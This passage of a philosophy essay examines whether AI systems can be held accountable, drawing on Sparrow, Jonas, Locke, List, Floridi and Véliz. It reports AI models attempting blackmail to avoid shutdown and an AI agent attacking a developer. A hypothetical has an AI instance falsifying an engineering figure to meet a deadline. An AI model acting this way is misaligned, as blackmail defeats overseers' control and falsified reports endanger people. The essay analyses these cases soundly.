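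This is a good answer, but it changes premise 3. A being no longer needs an expressive body of its own, as long as it belongs to a kind that normally has one. The cases also show that a person can express feelings with very little movement. After a stroke, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking to select one letter at a time, and its readers don't doubt that he had feelings.

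Ordinary letters raise the same difficulty. Someone may be convinced of a correspondent's remorse without ever meeting them. Art can also remain expressive when the artist's body is absent. *Wittgenstein, the Human Face, and the Expressive Content of Poetry* discusses a scale that runs from embodied arts such as dance to painting, where expressive traces remain after the painter has gone. Sparrow could reply that a correspondent still has a face that the reader could in principle see. That would answer the counterexample of letters, since premise 2 concerns only what people could tell in principle.

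But the recipient of a letter has other evidence. A remorseful embezzler may confess to thefts that nobody had discovered, repay the money at real cost and not steal when he next has the chance. One who is only irritated will probably just take more care not to be caught. Sparrow relies on this kind of evidence when he asks whether people would bury their robots, because he is judging the sincerity of a belief by what someone does over a long period. If conduct can help show that a belief is sincere, it can presumably do the same for remorse. Sparrow would answer that a machine could have been built to behave this way without feeling anything. That may be true, but the same objection applies to facial expressions, since a machine could also have been built to look sad.

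### A robot with a convincing face

Sparrow accepted in 2004 that engineers might one day build androids that looked exactly like human beings. He argued that they would still fail his test. Giving the filing cabinet legs and an animatronic face would not remove the doubt about what was going on inside it, because people who know that someone designed a machine can always ask what the design really does. Anyone whom an android had fooled would have to think again on learning what it was. (He also doubted that metal and plastic could ever match the expressive power of flesh.)

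The android in this version has every expression that premise 3 could require, but Sparrow still excludes it because of how it came to exist. His objection no longer depends on the face, so he needs a separate argument that manufacture matters so much. Parents also train children to say sorry, often well before the children mean it, and nobody concludes that the adults they become are only displaying remorse.

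His later papers are more open. In *Killer Robots* he allowed that if robots expressed suffering so well that people came to see them as fit to be punished, the robots could be responsible for what they did. They would then also be full moral persons with claims on people. He did not believe this would happen, but he left the question unsettled. In 2021 he wrote that if a machine established this sort of moral reality through its expressions and its place in people's daily lives, it would be unclear whether it was a machine at all.

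It is hard to hold both positions. If a convincing life among people would be enough, premise 4 describes only the machines that exist now, and engineers could in principle build ones that qualify. If nothing with a designer could qualify, the argument is no longer about expression. Sparrow's treatment of organic AI also suggests that the argument depends on life and identity, which a face does not supply. He left open whether an AI that controlled a living body might pass, and suspected that the answer would depend partly on whether it had a unique personal history or was a manufactured unit that its owners could replace.

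### Having remorse and detecting it

A critic could accept that people need to see a face to detect remorse, but argue that remorse can exist without one. Neptune existed long before astronomers discovered it, and an object without a face, such as a filing cabinet, might likewise feel remorse that nobody can detect.

Sparrow would reject the comparison. Astronomers knew what finding a planet would involve, but he thinks nothing would count as finding out that the cabinet was sorry, so the claim has no clear meaning. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind disagree, because they hold that a feeling is whatever state plays the right role in a system. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that damage causes and that makes a creature protect itself. On that view, the engineer with the wrong manual could trace the wiring and see which state played this role. Sparrow replies that the machine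 might still feel nothing. But he does not apply that doubt to human beings, and a functionalist will ask why it should be decisive only against machines.

Doctors have found signs of awareness in people who could not express it. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put an apparently unconscious patient in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers who followed the same instruction. The result shows that outward expression is not the only evidence of a mind. But the test relied on comparing her with people known to have minds, and researchers can't make that comparison for an object such as a filing cabinet.

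Sparrow and Flenady concede that their explanation is "properly controversial". They write that tying moral agency to a certain sort of body goes against arguably the dominant tradition in philosophy, broadly that of René Descartes, in which mental states have no necessary connection to their bodily expression. They do not try to refute this tradition, because their argument about testimony needs only the conclusion that machines are not moral agents. The concession is more serious for the question of accountability, because a follower of Descartes thinks that "remorse" refers to something inner that behaviour may or may not reveal, and will take Sparrow's description of faces and voices as an account of the evidence for remorse. Premise 2 then no longer follows from the meaning of the word. Sparrow also acknowledged in 2012 that his view might leave open the possibility of machines with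 moral standing that people could not recognise, and said that the issue was too large to settle there.

A weaker version of the argument holds despite these doubts. Accountability involves other people, who question someone and respond to what they learn, and they cannot give weight to remorse that no one could ever detect. This limits whom people can reasonably hold accountable, but it does not show that a being with undetectable remorse would be innocent of what it did.

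### Accountability without remorse

Gogoshin accepts that remorse matters greatly to human beings. The thought of future guilt influences what they choose, remorse punishes and reforms them when they choose badly, and people tend to trust only those who seem capable of it. But this may just be how human morality works. Perhaps a machine could detect what is morally significant and act on it without feeling remorse. Gogoshin also points out that most human wrongdoing comes from things like selfishness, impulsiveness and inattention, and that a machine might be better than people at following its own advice.

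Accountability matters most when someone has behaved badly. If Hal gave disastrous advice, it might explain the error, correct it and help to repair the damage. That would satisfy a good part of Bovens's definition of accountability, which does not mention remorse. But Mason (2015), in a doctoral thesis on guilt and remorse, argues that people who have done wrong ought to feel bad because feeling bad is part of being respectful, whether or not it leads to better outcomes. If he is right, a being that explained its error and repaired the damage, but could not care about the victim, would not give the victim everything they were owed.

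Sparrow says that his opponents work with an "attenuated notion of responsibility". He has a point, but much everyday accountability is attenuated in this way. A parole board may care very much whether a prisoner is sorry, but a tax office wants an explanation, the unpaid tax and a penalty, and the taxpayer's feelings are largely irrelevant. Accountability therefore does not always require remorse, even if remorse is central to the kind that people demand for serious wrongs.

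The penalty is harder to do without. A fine works on taxpayers because they would rather keep the money. Sparrow thinks that retribution requires suffering and that deterrence seems to require it too, but he allows that rehabilitation may not. Cogley disagrees with Sparrow in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, arguing that future military robots could be blameworthy and that whether to punish them depends on why people punish each other. If they do it only to change future conduct, retraining a machine might achieve that. But people also retrain machines that nobody blames, so retraining alone would not show that they held the machine responsible.

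### Text-only systems and robots

MJ Rathbun's apology to Shambaugh illustrates the difficulty Sparrow describes. The agent had no face or voice that could show remorse. Language models learn from human writing that is full of apologies, so a system can produce a graceful one whether or not it feels anything. The agent's later conduct gave little evidence of remorse either, since it went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh therefore had no good reason to read the apology as a sign of remorse, even if a remorseful program is conceivable.

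Giving such a system an expressive voice would not help much, because its makers could tune the voice to waver at the right moments. They could tune a robot's face in the same way. Suppose engineers put the model behind a chatbot into a robot that looked stricken whenever it apologised. The words and the process that chose them could be the same as before, so it would be strange if the new face made the model responsible for them.

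A robot could gain more from living among the same people for years. They would see whether it kept its promises when that meant giving something up, and whether it changed how it treated those it had harmed. If this convinced them that its remorse was genuine, then by Sparrow's own reasoning they would also have to treat it justly. They could not punish it without evidence or scrap it for convenience, and the doctor in Sparrow's hospital example might sometimes be right to save the robot and let the patient die.

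## The argument from organic life, vulnerability and lasting identity

Sparrow's question about AI in a living body concerned its history and whether its owners could replace it, not its face. Writers who look beyond the face often treat three claims as one: that an accountable being must be alive, have something to lose, and remain the same being over time. But something can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A company has money and a reputation to lose, though it is not alive. A bronze statue can remain the same statue for two thousand years, though it has no stake in lasting. Being alive is also not enough to make something accountable, since a bacterium is alive and nobody asks it to explain itself.

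### Jonas on staying alive

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, made the fullest case for the importance of life. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he tried to describe organisms without treating them as either machines or minds attached to machines.

Jonas started from metabolism. A stone lasts because its matter stays in place, whereas a dog takes in food, water and air and gives off waste, so its matter changes throughout its life. The dog would die if this exchange stopped. *La rivoluzione ontologica di Hans Jonas* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2009) summarises his view that an organism's identity does not coincide with its matter, although the organism always needs new matter from its surroundings. The organism persists as a form, which for Jonas meant an organisation that keeps itself going.

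Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, explains that an organism is free of any particular piece of matter but always needs more matter, and nothing guarantees that it will get it. It therefore has a stake in what happens to it. Jonas thought this freedom grows by degrees. A plant's roots touch its food, while an animal has to sense food at a distance, want it and go after it. People can choose aims that have little to do with survival.

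Marcos objects that Jonas uses the word "freedom" too broadly, since a plant's ability to replace its matter may have little in common with a person's ability to choose. He adds that Jonas criticised the same habit in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, where researchers described their devices as perceptive, intelligent and sometimes even emotional. Jonas thought this vocabulary made it too easy to credit machines with intelligence and to think of people as complicated robots.

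An AI model can also move from one chip to another and remain the same model, so independence from particular matter doesn't distinguish organisms from machines. Jonas answered that a machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to stay active to exist. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, since a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, almost stop its metabolism for years and revive when it gets wet. But present AI models are much further from Jonas's description of an organism, because engineers maintain them, and a model stored on a disk doesn't have to do anything to last.

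In 2009 the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied Jonas's contrast to AI. They argued that robots of the time had no goals of their own, because the robots' existence did not depend on what they did. They were trying to explain what it takes for anything to matter to a system, which is a more basic question than whether anyone may blame it.

### From need to responsibility

Jonas later wrote about responsibility in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that every organism has at least one purpose, its own continuation, and that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. He thought people could grasp the second claim with "intuitive certainty". Beings with purposes therefore have a moral claim on anyone who can recognise it. Human beings can recognise it, and modern technology has given them the power to ruin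 the conditions of life. Since Jonas held that anyone who can take responsibility must take it, he concluded that people must act so that human life on Earth can continue.

The move from having purposes to being good is the hardest to accept. A cholera bacterium maintains itself as persistently as the patient it is killing, and a doctor has no obvious reason to regard its success as good. Jonas thought some living things were worth more than others, but that ranking also rests on intuition. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, finds something naive and even troubling in such a direct appeal to nature. Franzini Tibaldeo thinks the standard objections fail because they depend on concepts of being and nature that Jonas had revised, but this defence will persuade only readers who accept the revision.

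Even if the reasoning holds, the kind of responsibility it establishes is different from accountability. Jonas's model is a parent looking after a newborn. As Chernilo notes, this duty does not rest on reciprocity, so the parent must care for the child even though the child owes nothing in return. Being alive makes the newborn a moral patient, someone others are responsible *for*.

Jonas named three conditions for answering for past deeds: the agent's actions affect the world, the agent controls them, and the agent can to some extent foresee the results. Metabolism is not among them, so anyone who concludes that only living things can be accountable has to add a premise to what Jonas wrote. The most plausible one is that people can hold a being to account only if it has something to lose.

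### The vulnerability gap

In *Find the Gap*, the University of Edinburgh philosophers Vallor and Vierkant (2024) develop a version of that premise without relying on Jonas. They first reject the usual explanation of why AI causes trouble for responsibility, that nobody knows or controls well enough what a learning machine will do. They argue that people have much the same problem with their own behavior. They cite experiments in which national flags or pictures of disgusted faces seemed to influence people's choices without their noticing, and evidence that people often make up the reasons they give for their actions.

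Researchers dispute how far such experiments can be reproduced, as Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge, but one of their examples does not depend on those experiments. A doctor misses a diagnosis, and the patient is left permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, the doctor does not know why she read the symptoms as she did. She is still the one who must answer to the patient, whether or not she is to blame.

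In their view, this works because doctor and patient are vulnerable to each other. The patient's health is at stake, and so are the doctor's reputation, confidence, income and professional standing. Their argument draws on philosophers such as Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas, who regard responsible agency as something people have to keep practising, more like a skill such as mountain biking than a trait such as lactose intolerance. If the patient tells the doctor how betrayed he feels, she may start checking uncertain diagnoses with a colleague. On this account, blame is justified partly because it helps people become better agents.

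In a second version, the patient uploads his test results to an AI system, which makes the same mistake. A medical professional occasionally checks samples of the system's output, as part of a team of engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient. The software cannot feel his anger, and it is unclear which member of the team ought to face it. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, and they consider the human half of it the bigger problem. If a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, she would clearly have to answer for the mistake, even if she could not explain the output either. This comparison supports their diagnosis well, because it changes the number of people involved but leaves the system just as hard to understand. It also shows that the gap is not unique to AI. Vallor and Vierkant say that large companies have long had the same problem,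 which AI makes worse.

Vulnerability alone is not enough for accountability. One example is an airline clerk who can only read out what a screen says about a cancelled flight. A stranded passenger's anger can hurt the clerk, but the clerk did not cause the problem and cannot solve it, so the anger is misdirected and nobody improves as a result.

It is less clear that vulnerability is always necessary for accountability. Suppose a dying man with no money, friends or conscience poisons his neighbour. No penalty could make much difference to his future, and no reproach would affect him, but most people would say that he owes an answer for what he did. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that he belongs to a kind of being that reproach can normally affect. The argument about expressive bodies needed the same retreat from the individual to the kind to cover people with paralysed faces. Vulnerability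 seems to explain why holding people to account usually does some good better than it explains why a particular wrongdoer owes an account.

Vallor and Vierkant also exclude machines on the separate ground that machines do not understand moral reasons. They reject Gogoshin's earlier proposal that a machine could be a responsible agent if it reliably behaved according to moral norms. They point out that people can steer an asteroid away from the Earth without making the asteroid responsible. This comparison works against simple machines, but it is weaker against a language model that can restate a criticism and change its plan in response. For such a system, they need to show that no understanding is involved. They also treat it as obvious, without argument, that machines are not sentient.

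### A future that can be made worse

Deb Roy, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connects vulnerability to identity. His essay *Words Without Consequence* (Roy, 2026) considers what happens when there is speech without a speaker. It appeared in *The Atlantic* on 15 February 2026, four days after MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh. In a passage that MIT News quotes, Roy writes that social sanctions, legal penalties and loss of reputation "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". He thinks a large language model provides no such agent.

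MJ Rathbun fits his description, since its operator could have answered any ban by opening another account.

Roy's condition requires that something both last over time and be capable of being worse off. The bronze statue lasts but cannot be worse off. A creature that felt intense pain but existed for only a second could be badly off, but nobody could ask it to explain itself later. Penalties come after the wrong, so somebody has to establish that whoever receives the penalty is the one who did it.

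### Locke on persons

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic account of lasting identity in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He thought that an oak remains the same oak from sapling to great tree because its changing particles take part in one continuing life, and that the same holds for a human animal, which he called a "man". This anticipated part of what Jonas later said about organisms.

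Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same self at different times and places. He held that past actions belong to a person through consciousness of them, which readers usually take to mean roughly memory. He called "person" a "forensic" term, meaning one for use in courts, because its purpose is to assign actions and their merit. He also limited it to intelligent agents who are capable of a law and of happiness and misery, so his definition includes having something to lose.

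Locke thought that if a prince's consciousness passed into a cobbler's body, that person would be the same person as the prince and accountable only for the prince's actions. He also imagined that Socrates awake and Socrates asleep shared no consciousness. Punishing one for the other's thoughts, he thought, would be like punishing a man for what his twin had done because the two looked alike.

Locke's test does not rule out machines from the start, because it allows that a person could in principle leave their living body. Many later philosophers widened the test beyond memory. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count the minds (if any) in a language model, describes a common view that a person's identity depends on the persistence of memories, beliefs, desires and character.

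### One wrong and three instances

Suppose an engineering firm runs one AI model as three instances. Instance A is checking a footbridge, B a school roof and C a car park. B finds that a roof beam is too weak, but it lowers the load figure and reports that the roof is safe so that it can finish on time. A contractor notices the change before building starts.

B still has the record of the job in its context, the text it can refer to as it runs. If the firm wants to ask one of the three why the figure changed, B is the one to ask, although it may invent a reason, as people do. A and C are in the position of the innocent twin. The firm would be wise to recheck the footbridge and the car park, because the flaw may be in the model, which might do the same thing again under the same pressure. But this is a precaution, like a carmaker's recall of every car with a faulty design, and B is still the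 one that changed the figure.

What "B" refers to depends on how one counts individuals. *Where is the Mind?* sets out options from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes a virtual instance, which is the model running through a single conversation, from a thread, which continues when another model takes over the conversation. If the firm's provider had switched models halfway through the roof job, the two halves would belong to different virtual instances but to the same thread. *Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance. For accountability the thread looks more useful, since the later model would have inherited the record of what the earlier one did, and Locke cared more about consciousness of a deed than about what carried that consciousness.

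The firm now erases B's memory. B starts its next job with the same trained network as A and C and nothing in its context about the roof. Only a label in the firm's files links the altered figure to B rather than to A or C. B could read the old log and comment on it, but so could A. On Locke's test, nobody is left to hold accountable. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) similarly treats each running instance as a separate subject when asking which AI systems might be conscious. On that view, if erasing B's memory means shutting B down and starting a fresh copy, the wrongdoer no longer exists. An owner could then end an AI's accountability just by deleting a file.

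Finally, the firm has the model retrained to stop altering figures and loads the new version into all three instances. If this was B's punishment, A and C received it too, although they had done nothing. It is also doubtful that B received it. *When Should We Protect AI?* holds that a major update may replace one subject with another. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) sets a stricter test, under which two systems of one kind are identical at a given time only if they perform the same function to the same specifications and are equally trustworthy. A faulty copy is therefore not identical to a working one. If the same standard applied across time, successful retraining would replace B with a different system.

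That standard could suit a hospital that has approved one version of a diagnostic tool and wants to know whether the approval covers another. It would be a poor rule for accountability, because people who reformed would no longer be answerable for what they did before. A person's character usually changes gradually, and others can keep track of the person throughout. But the firm could have kept the old model and B's log on a disk, and could restore B after B's replacement had supposedly been punished.

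### Amnesia and edited memories

People can also forget what they have done. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and, after several strokes, said he could not remember it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that forgetting a crime does not in itself bar a prisoner's execution, and that the test is whether he can rationally understand why the state intends to punish him. The distinction between remembering a crime and understanding the punishment is sensible, whatever one thinks of the death penalty. A driver who injures a pedestrian and cannot remember the crash can still learn what happened, accept that he did it and apologise.

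Reading its log would not put B in the same position. Nobody doubts who drove the car, because a continuous living body connects the man at the wheel with the man in the hospital bed, and most of his character, relationships and debts come with it. B has no such link to the roof, and it shares its character with A and C. Life therefore has a modest role in human accountability, because it keeps a deed attached to someone who has forgotten it. But this is a practical function, and other arrangements might provide it.

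Persistent memory is the obvious way to give an AI system a lasting identity. A system that kept text files like MJ Rathbun's for many years could recall an old decision and explain it. But anyone with access to the files can copy them. Two agents would then remember the same attack. Both would count as its author under Locke's test, and penalizing one would not affect the other.

An operator could also paste B's memories into C, which would then seem to remember falsifying the figures for a roof it had never seen. Locke recognised that a being might seem to remember doing what another had done, and he trusted God's goodness to prevent such an error from deciding anyone's reward or punishment. AI operators offer no such guarantee, so a machine's memory would need an independent check, perhaps logs signed with a key that neither the agent nor its operator could use to alter past entries. This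 would help expose false memories, though it would not stop people from making copies.

### Deposits, shutdown and artificial metabolism

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) try to supply both the lasting identity and the stake. They imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and works with AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the connection.

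Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human being, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Deterrence needs the thick kind, because a penalty that falls on a different AI gives the wrongdoer no reason to behave. They propose companies that people own but AIs run. The company would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, so an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to protect those assets and to share control only with AIs that had the same goal. They stress that none of this requires the AI to be conscious.

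This is a plausible account of deterrence. A deposit would work in the same way if losing it obstructed the AI's goal and the owner did not top up the account after every fine. But the lasting identity belongs to the company, whose individual AIs may be replaced. And a system that avoids fraud only to keep its computing power has no reason to avoid fraud that nobody will detect. Some people are like this too, but the doctor in Vallor and Vierkant's example also minds having hurt her patient, which can make her more careful when nobody is checking.

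Threatening to shut a system down looks like a more serious stake. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, so a threat can change what such models do. This does not show that they mind being shut down, just as MJ Rathbun's apology did not show that it felt remorse. The results are also discouraging for anyone who hopes to create accountability this way, because an agent that blackmails the people judging it is escaping accountability. Shutdown is also not much like death if the owner can restart the system.

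Engineers could try to give a machine an artificial metabolism. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University described robots made of magnetic bars that can grow by taking in more bars from their surroundings or from other robots. A later machine might have to find its own power and spare parts to keep running, which would give it a stake in its own survival much like the one Jonas saw in organisms. But plants have such a stake without being morally accountable, so engineers would still have to build a machine that could understand a complaint and respond to it. If that machine also had a lasting identity and something it minded losing, it is hard to see what the metabolism would add to the case for holding it accountable.

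## Accounts of responsibility that need no body

People hold companies responsible, although a company has no body and no feelings of its own. They blame an oil company for a spill, demand an apology from it, and get angry if the apology seems insincere. If they are right to do this, accountability does not require a body, and a machine might be accountable on the same terms as a company.

### Companies as responsible agents

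In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that a company in this position can be to blame in its own right, beyond any blame its employees bear.

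List rejects one tempting argument for this view. When the blame that individuals deserve seems too small for the harm, the convenience of blaming a company for the rest does not show that the company deserves it. If a crowd tramples people because of a combination of movements that nobody could have foreseen, nobody is to blame. He therefore has to explain what a company has that a crowd lacks.

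He and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit had offered an answer in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On their view, others can properly hold an agent responsible for a choice if the agent meets three conditions:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options morally.
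3. It controls which option it takes.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) stresses the ability to make moral judgements and act on them, which animals lack even though they pursue goals. He thinks companies can have this ability through ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can challenge a well-organised company with reasons and get reasons back, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

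A company can reach a decision that none of its members supports, which counts against the sceptic's view that the people on the committee do all the judging. Suppose a toy company sells a toy only if it is safe for toddlers, its label is clear and the factory meets the required standard. Three directors settle each question by majority vote.

| | Safe for toddlers? | Clear label? | Factory up to standard? | Sell the toy? |
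|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company's procedure can put a toy on sale even when every director thinks it should not be sold. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group that wants consistent views cannot always take its view on each question from its members' views on that same question.

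The decision to sell belongs to the company in a way that it belongs to no director. The directors are still not innocent, since each of them could see the result and object to it. List accepts that people share responsibility if they knowingly carried out what the company did, authorised it or designed the company's procedures, but he denies that their shares must add up to the total responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that this way of counting is confused, because a bad event does not generate a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must receive.

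List extends his argument to machines by treating a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. Companies and AI systems can both represent how things are, have goals and act on them. If a company can meet the conditions for responsibility, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not, though he does not claim that any system of the time met them. He also argues that the makers of such a system would not automatically bear all the responsibility for what it does, just as parents do not normally answer for what their adult children do.

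Bhargava and Velasquez think the comparison between companies and AI systems fails because a company consists of human beings and acts through them, while an AI system does neither. This difference matters most for sanctions. Pettit himself argued that punishing a company gives its shareholders a reason to keep a closer watch on the board. A program contains no shareholders who can lose money or managers who can lose their jobs.

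List says that it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, as long as the company as a whole does. A machine could do the same by a different mechanism. That seems right about judging and explaining, but it doesn't help with sanctions. List suggests backing an AI system with assets or insurance, but as with a deposit, the owner may be the one who bears the loss. Companies are therefore a good precedent for a machine that has to give people reasons, but a much weaker one for a machine that people could punish.

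### Accountability without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask for much less than List does. They count something as an agent if it has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

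Whether something has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. A machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built in the early 1960s shows why the level matters. It played noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it could face, with coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, and after a lost game removed the beads that had led to the loss.

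On Floridi and Sanders's definition, the matchboxes are adaptable only for someone who watches a hundred games and hasn't read the operator's instructions. That person sees a player that changes its rules and improves. Someone who watches a single game sees a player with fixed odds of making each move, and anyone who has read the instructions sees one unchanging rule about adding and removing beads.

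Morality then becomes a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. A machine that dispenses medicines in a hospital might have a maximum dose as its threshold, so one overdose would make it evil. Most people would hesitate to call a nurse evil for one mistake, so the word has lost some of its usual meaning here.

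Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they want to judge what machines do without asking whether machines have minds. In a passage quoted in *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), they write that an agent is morally accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of that act, even if it lacks the intentional states that responsibility requires. The dispenser could then be accountable for the overdose without being to blame for it.

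Accountability in this weak sense is close to merely causing a harm, except that the cause must also be able to adapt. The choice of level could also seem to excuse a machine's designer. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. A user may see a program that rewrites its own rules, while the designer sees the rules they wrote for that rewriting. Describing the program differently does not change what the designer did, so the designer still has to answer for those rules.

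### Freedom and feeling

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), takes a position between List's and the view that machines are morally neutral. She argues that computers, unlike stones, are moral entities because people make and use them with aims in mind. A spam filter, for example, blocks certain messages because somebody wanted to get rid of them. But computers are not moral agents in her view, because they have no mental states, and even if someone interpreted them as having some, they would lack the intentions to act that arise from an agent's freedom.

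List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that machines could have free will in the sense that matters. He points out that judges can tell a planned crime from a sleepwalker's accident by asking whether the person was pursuing a goal, had alternatives and controlled what he did. They don't need to ask whether he could break the laws of nature. List proposes that a machine has free will if there are good explanatory reasons to see it as having all three capacities.

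This answers Johnson if freedom consists of those capacities, but it sets a low standard for having goals, since List accepts that people can interpret even a thermostat as having representations and aims. The ability to make moral judgements is therefore the condition that would keep most machines from being responsible, and Johnson's appeal to freedom does not show that machines must lack that ability.

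*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* raises a different difficulty, that robots are engineered and so cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. But people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Robots differ more clearly from people in that an engineer can keep rewriting a robot's values, while parents have to persuade their children. This is a good reason to hold the engineer responsible while the engineer has this power, but it does not show that a robot could never be responsible for its own actions if its makers had given up that power.

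Véliz thinks machines cannot act for moral reasons because they lack feeling. She adapts the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without experiences. Her "moral zombies" give to charity and betray people as human beings do, but feel no empathy, shame or remorse. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it steps off. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. She argues that a being must be able to feel in order to value anything, and must value something in order to act for moral reasons. She regards present algorithms as partial moral zombies because they make some of the decisions people make but feel nothing.

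Véliz also rejects Floridi and Sanders's separation of accountability from responsibility. She argues that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. She warns that blaming machines would let the people who built and used them escape blame, and she calls punishing a robot "mere staging".

The foot example suits Véliz's argument because the wrong consists of causing pain. Other wrongs depend less on how anything feels. A teacher can see, without imagining anyone's suffering, that it is unfair to give identical exam scripts different marks. Véliz could reply that a teacher without feelings would not care about fairness. But then her argument would also count against holding companies responsible, because they have no feelings apart from those of their members.

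In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for those acts. This distinction preserves what is useful in Floridi and Sanders's without calling a machine "accountable" when it has nobody to answer to. Semler still thinks a moral agent without consciousness could not fill some of the roles people have in a moral community.

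### Correcting behaviour

Some philosophers treat praise and blame mainly as ways of influencing conduct. Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, argued in 1930 that the person responsible for an act is the one whose motives a punishment would have to change. If the purpose of holding someone responsible is correction, machines seem to be promising candidates for responsibility, because engineers can change how machines behave.

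Masley goes further in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, a reply to the rule attributed to IBM. He thinks that people who call computers unaccountable mean that nobody can punish a computer socially. But he sees social punishment as only a clumsy means to better behaviour. Engineers can monitor a computer closely, look for the fault and reprogram it, or replace every copy at once. Doing the equivalent to people, with constant surveillance and brain surgery, would be monstrous even if it worked.

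One of Masley's examples is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Human drivers who hit animals often speed away before anyone can read the number plate, whereas a Waymo has its brand painted on the side. Much of the accountability in this example belongs to the company, though the example is still a good reason to prefer a well-monitored car to a careless driver. Masley says that a large company is easy to identify and complain to, and that bad publicity costs it money, but Shambaugh had no such company to complain to about MJ Rathbun.

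Repairing or retraining a machine differs from calling it to account. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described a similar difference in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We can regard a person as someone to manage, cure or train, but while we do, we cannot fully resent them or reason with them as we would with a responsible adult. Brain surgery might stop a dishonest employee from stealing without his having to see that stealing was wrong.

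A more careful corrective account, which Vallor and Vierkant take from McGeer and Vargas, avoids this objection. It holds that blame improves people because they understand it and change what they do in response, so how someone is corrected matters as well as the result. Véliz says that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a similar argument, that a machine asked why it did something could at best give a history of causes. People could repair such a machine but not hold it to account. If a machine could recognise that a complaint was justified and change its conduct for that reason, it could be accountable on a corrective account.

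### Sharing responsibility with machines

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, proposed in November 2025 that people stop looking for a single responsible party when AI causes harm. According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, Noh accepts that AI systems form no intentions and cannot understand the moral meaning of what they do, and that the people who work with them often cannot predict their behaviour. Drawing on Floridi and others, Noh would spread responsibility across developers, operators, users and, in some cases, the AI systems themselves. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility of Both Humans and AI in AI-Caused Harm* describes this shared responsibility as a duty to monitor and modify AI systems, and to disconnect or delete them when necessary. The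 systems themselves share the duty if they are autonomous enough.

This is sensible advice for the people involved. After a harm that nobody foresaw, someone still has to prevent it from happening again, and can have that duty even if nobody was at fault. The machine's share of responsibility is harder to understand. A system could check its own outputs and shut itself down, but a boiler's safety valve also releases steam without having a duty to do so. If Noh means more than automatic checks of this kind, the system would presumably have to recognise that it owed something to others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems cannot understand the moral meaning of what they do.

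Sharing responsibility can also make it harder for a victim to get an answer. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contributed to a harm that it is difficult to say who is responsible. Adding a machine gives each of those people one more party to blame. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap arising from AI reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency. If that is right, giving the machine a share of responsibility solves nothing, and we still have to find out which people and organizations should have acted.

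### A loan system that discriminates

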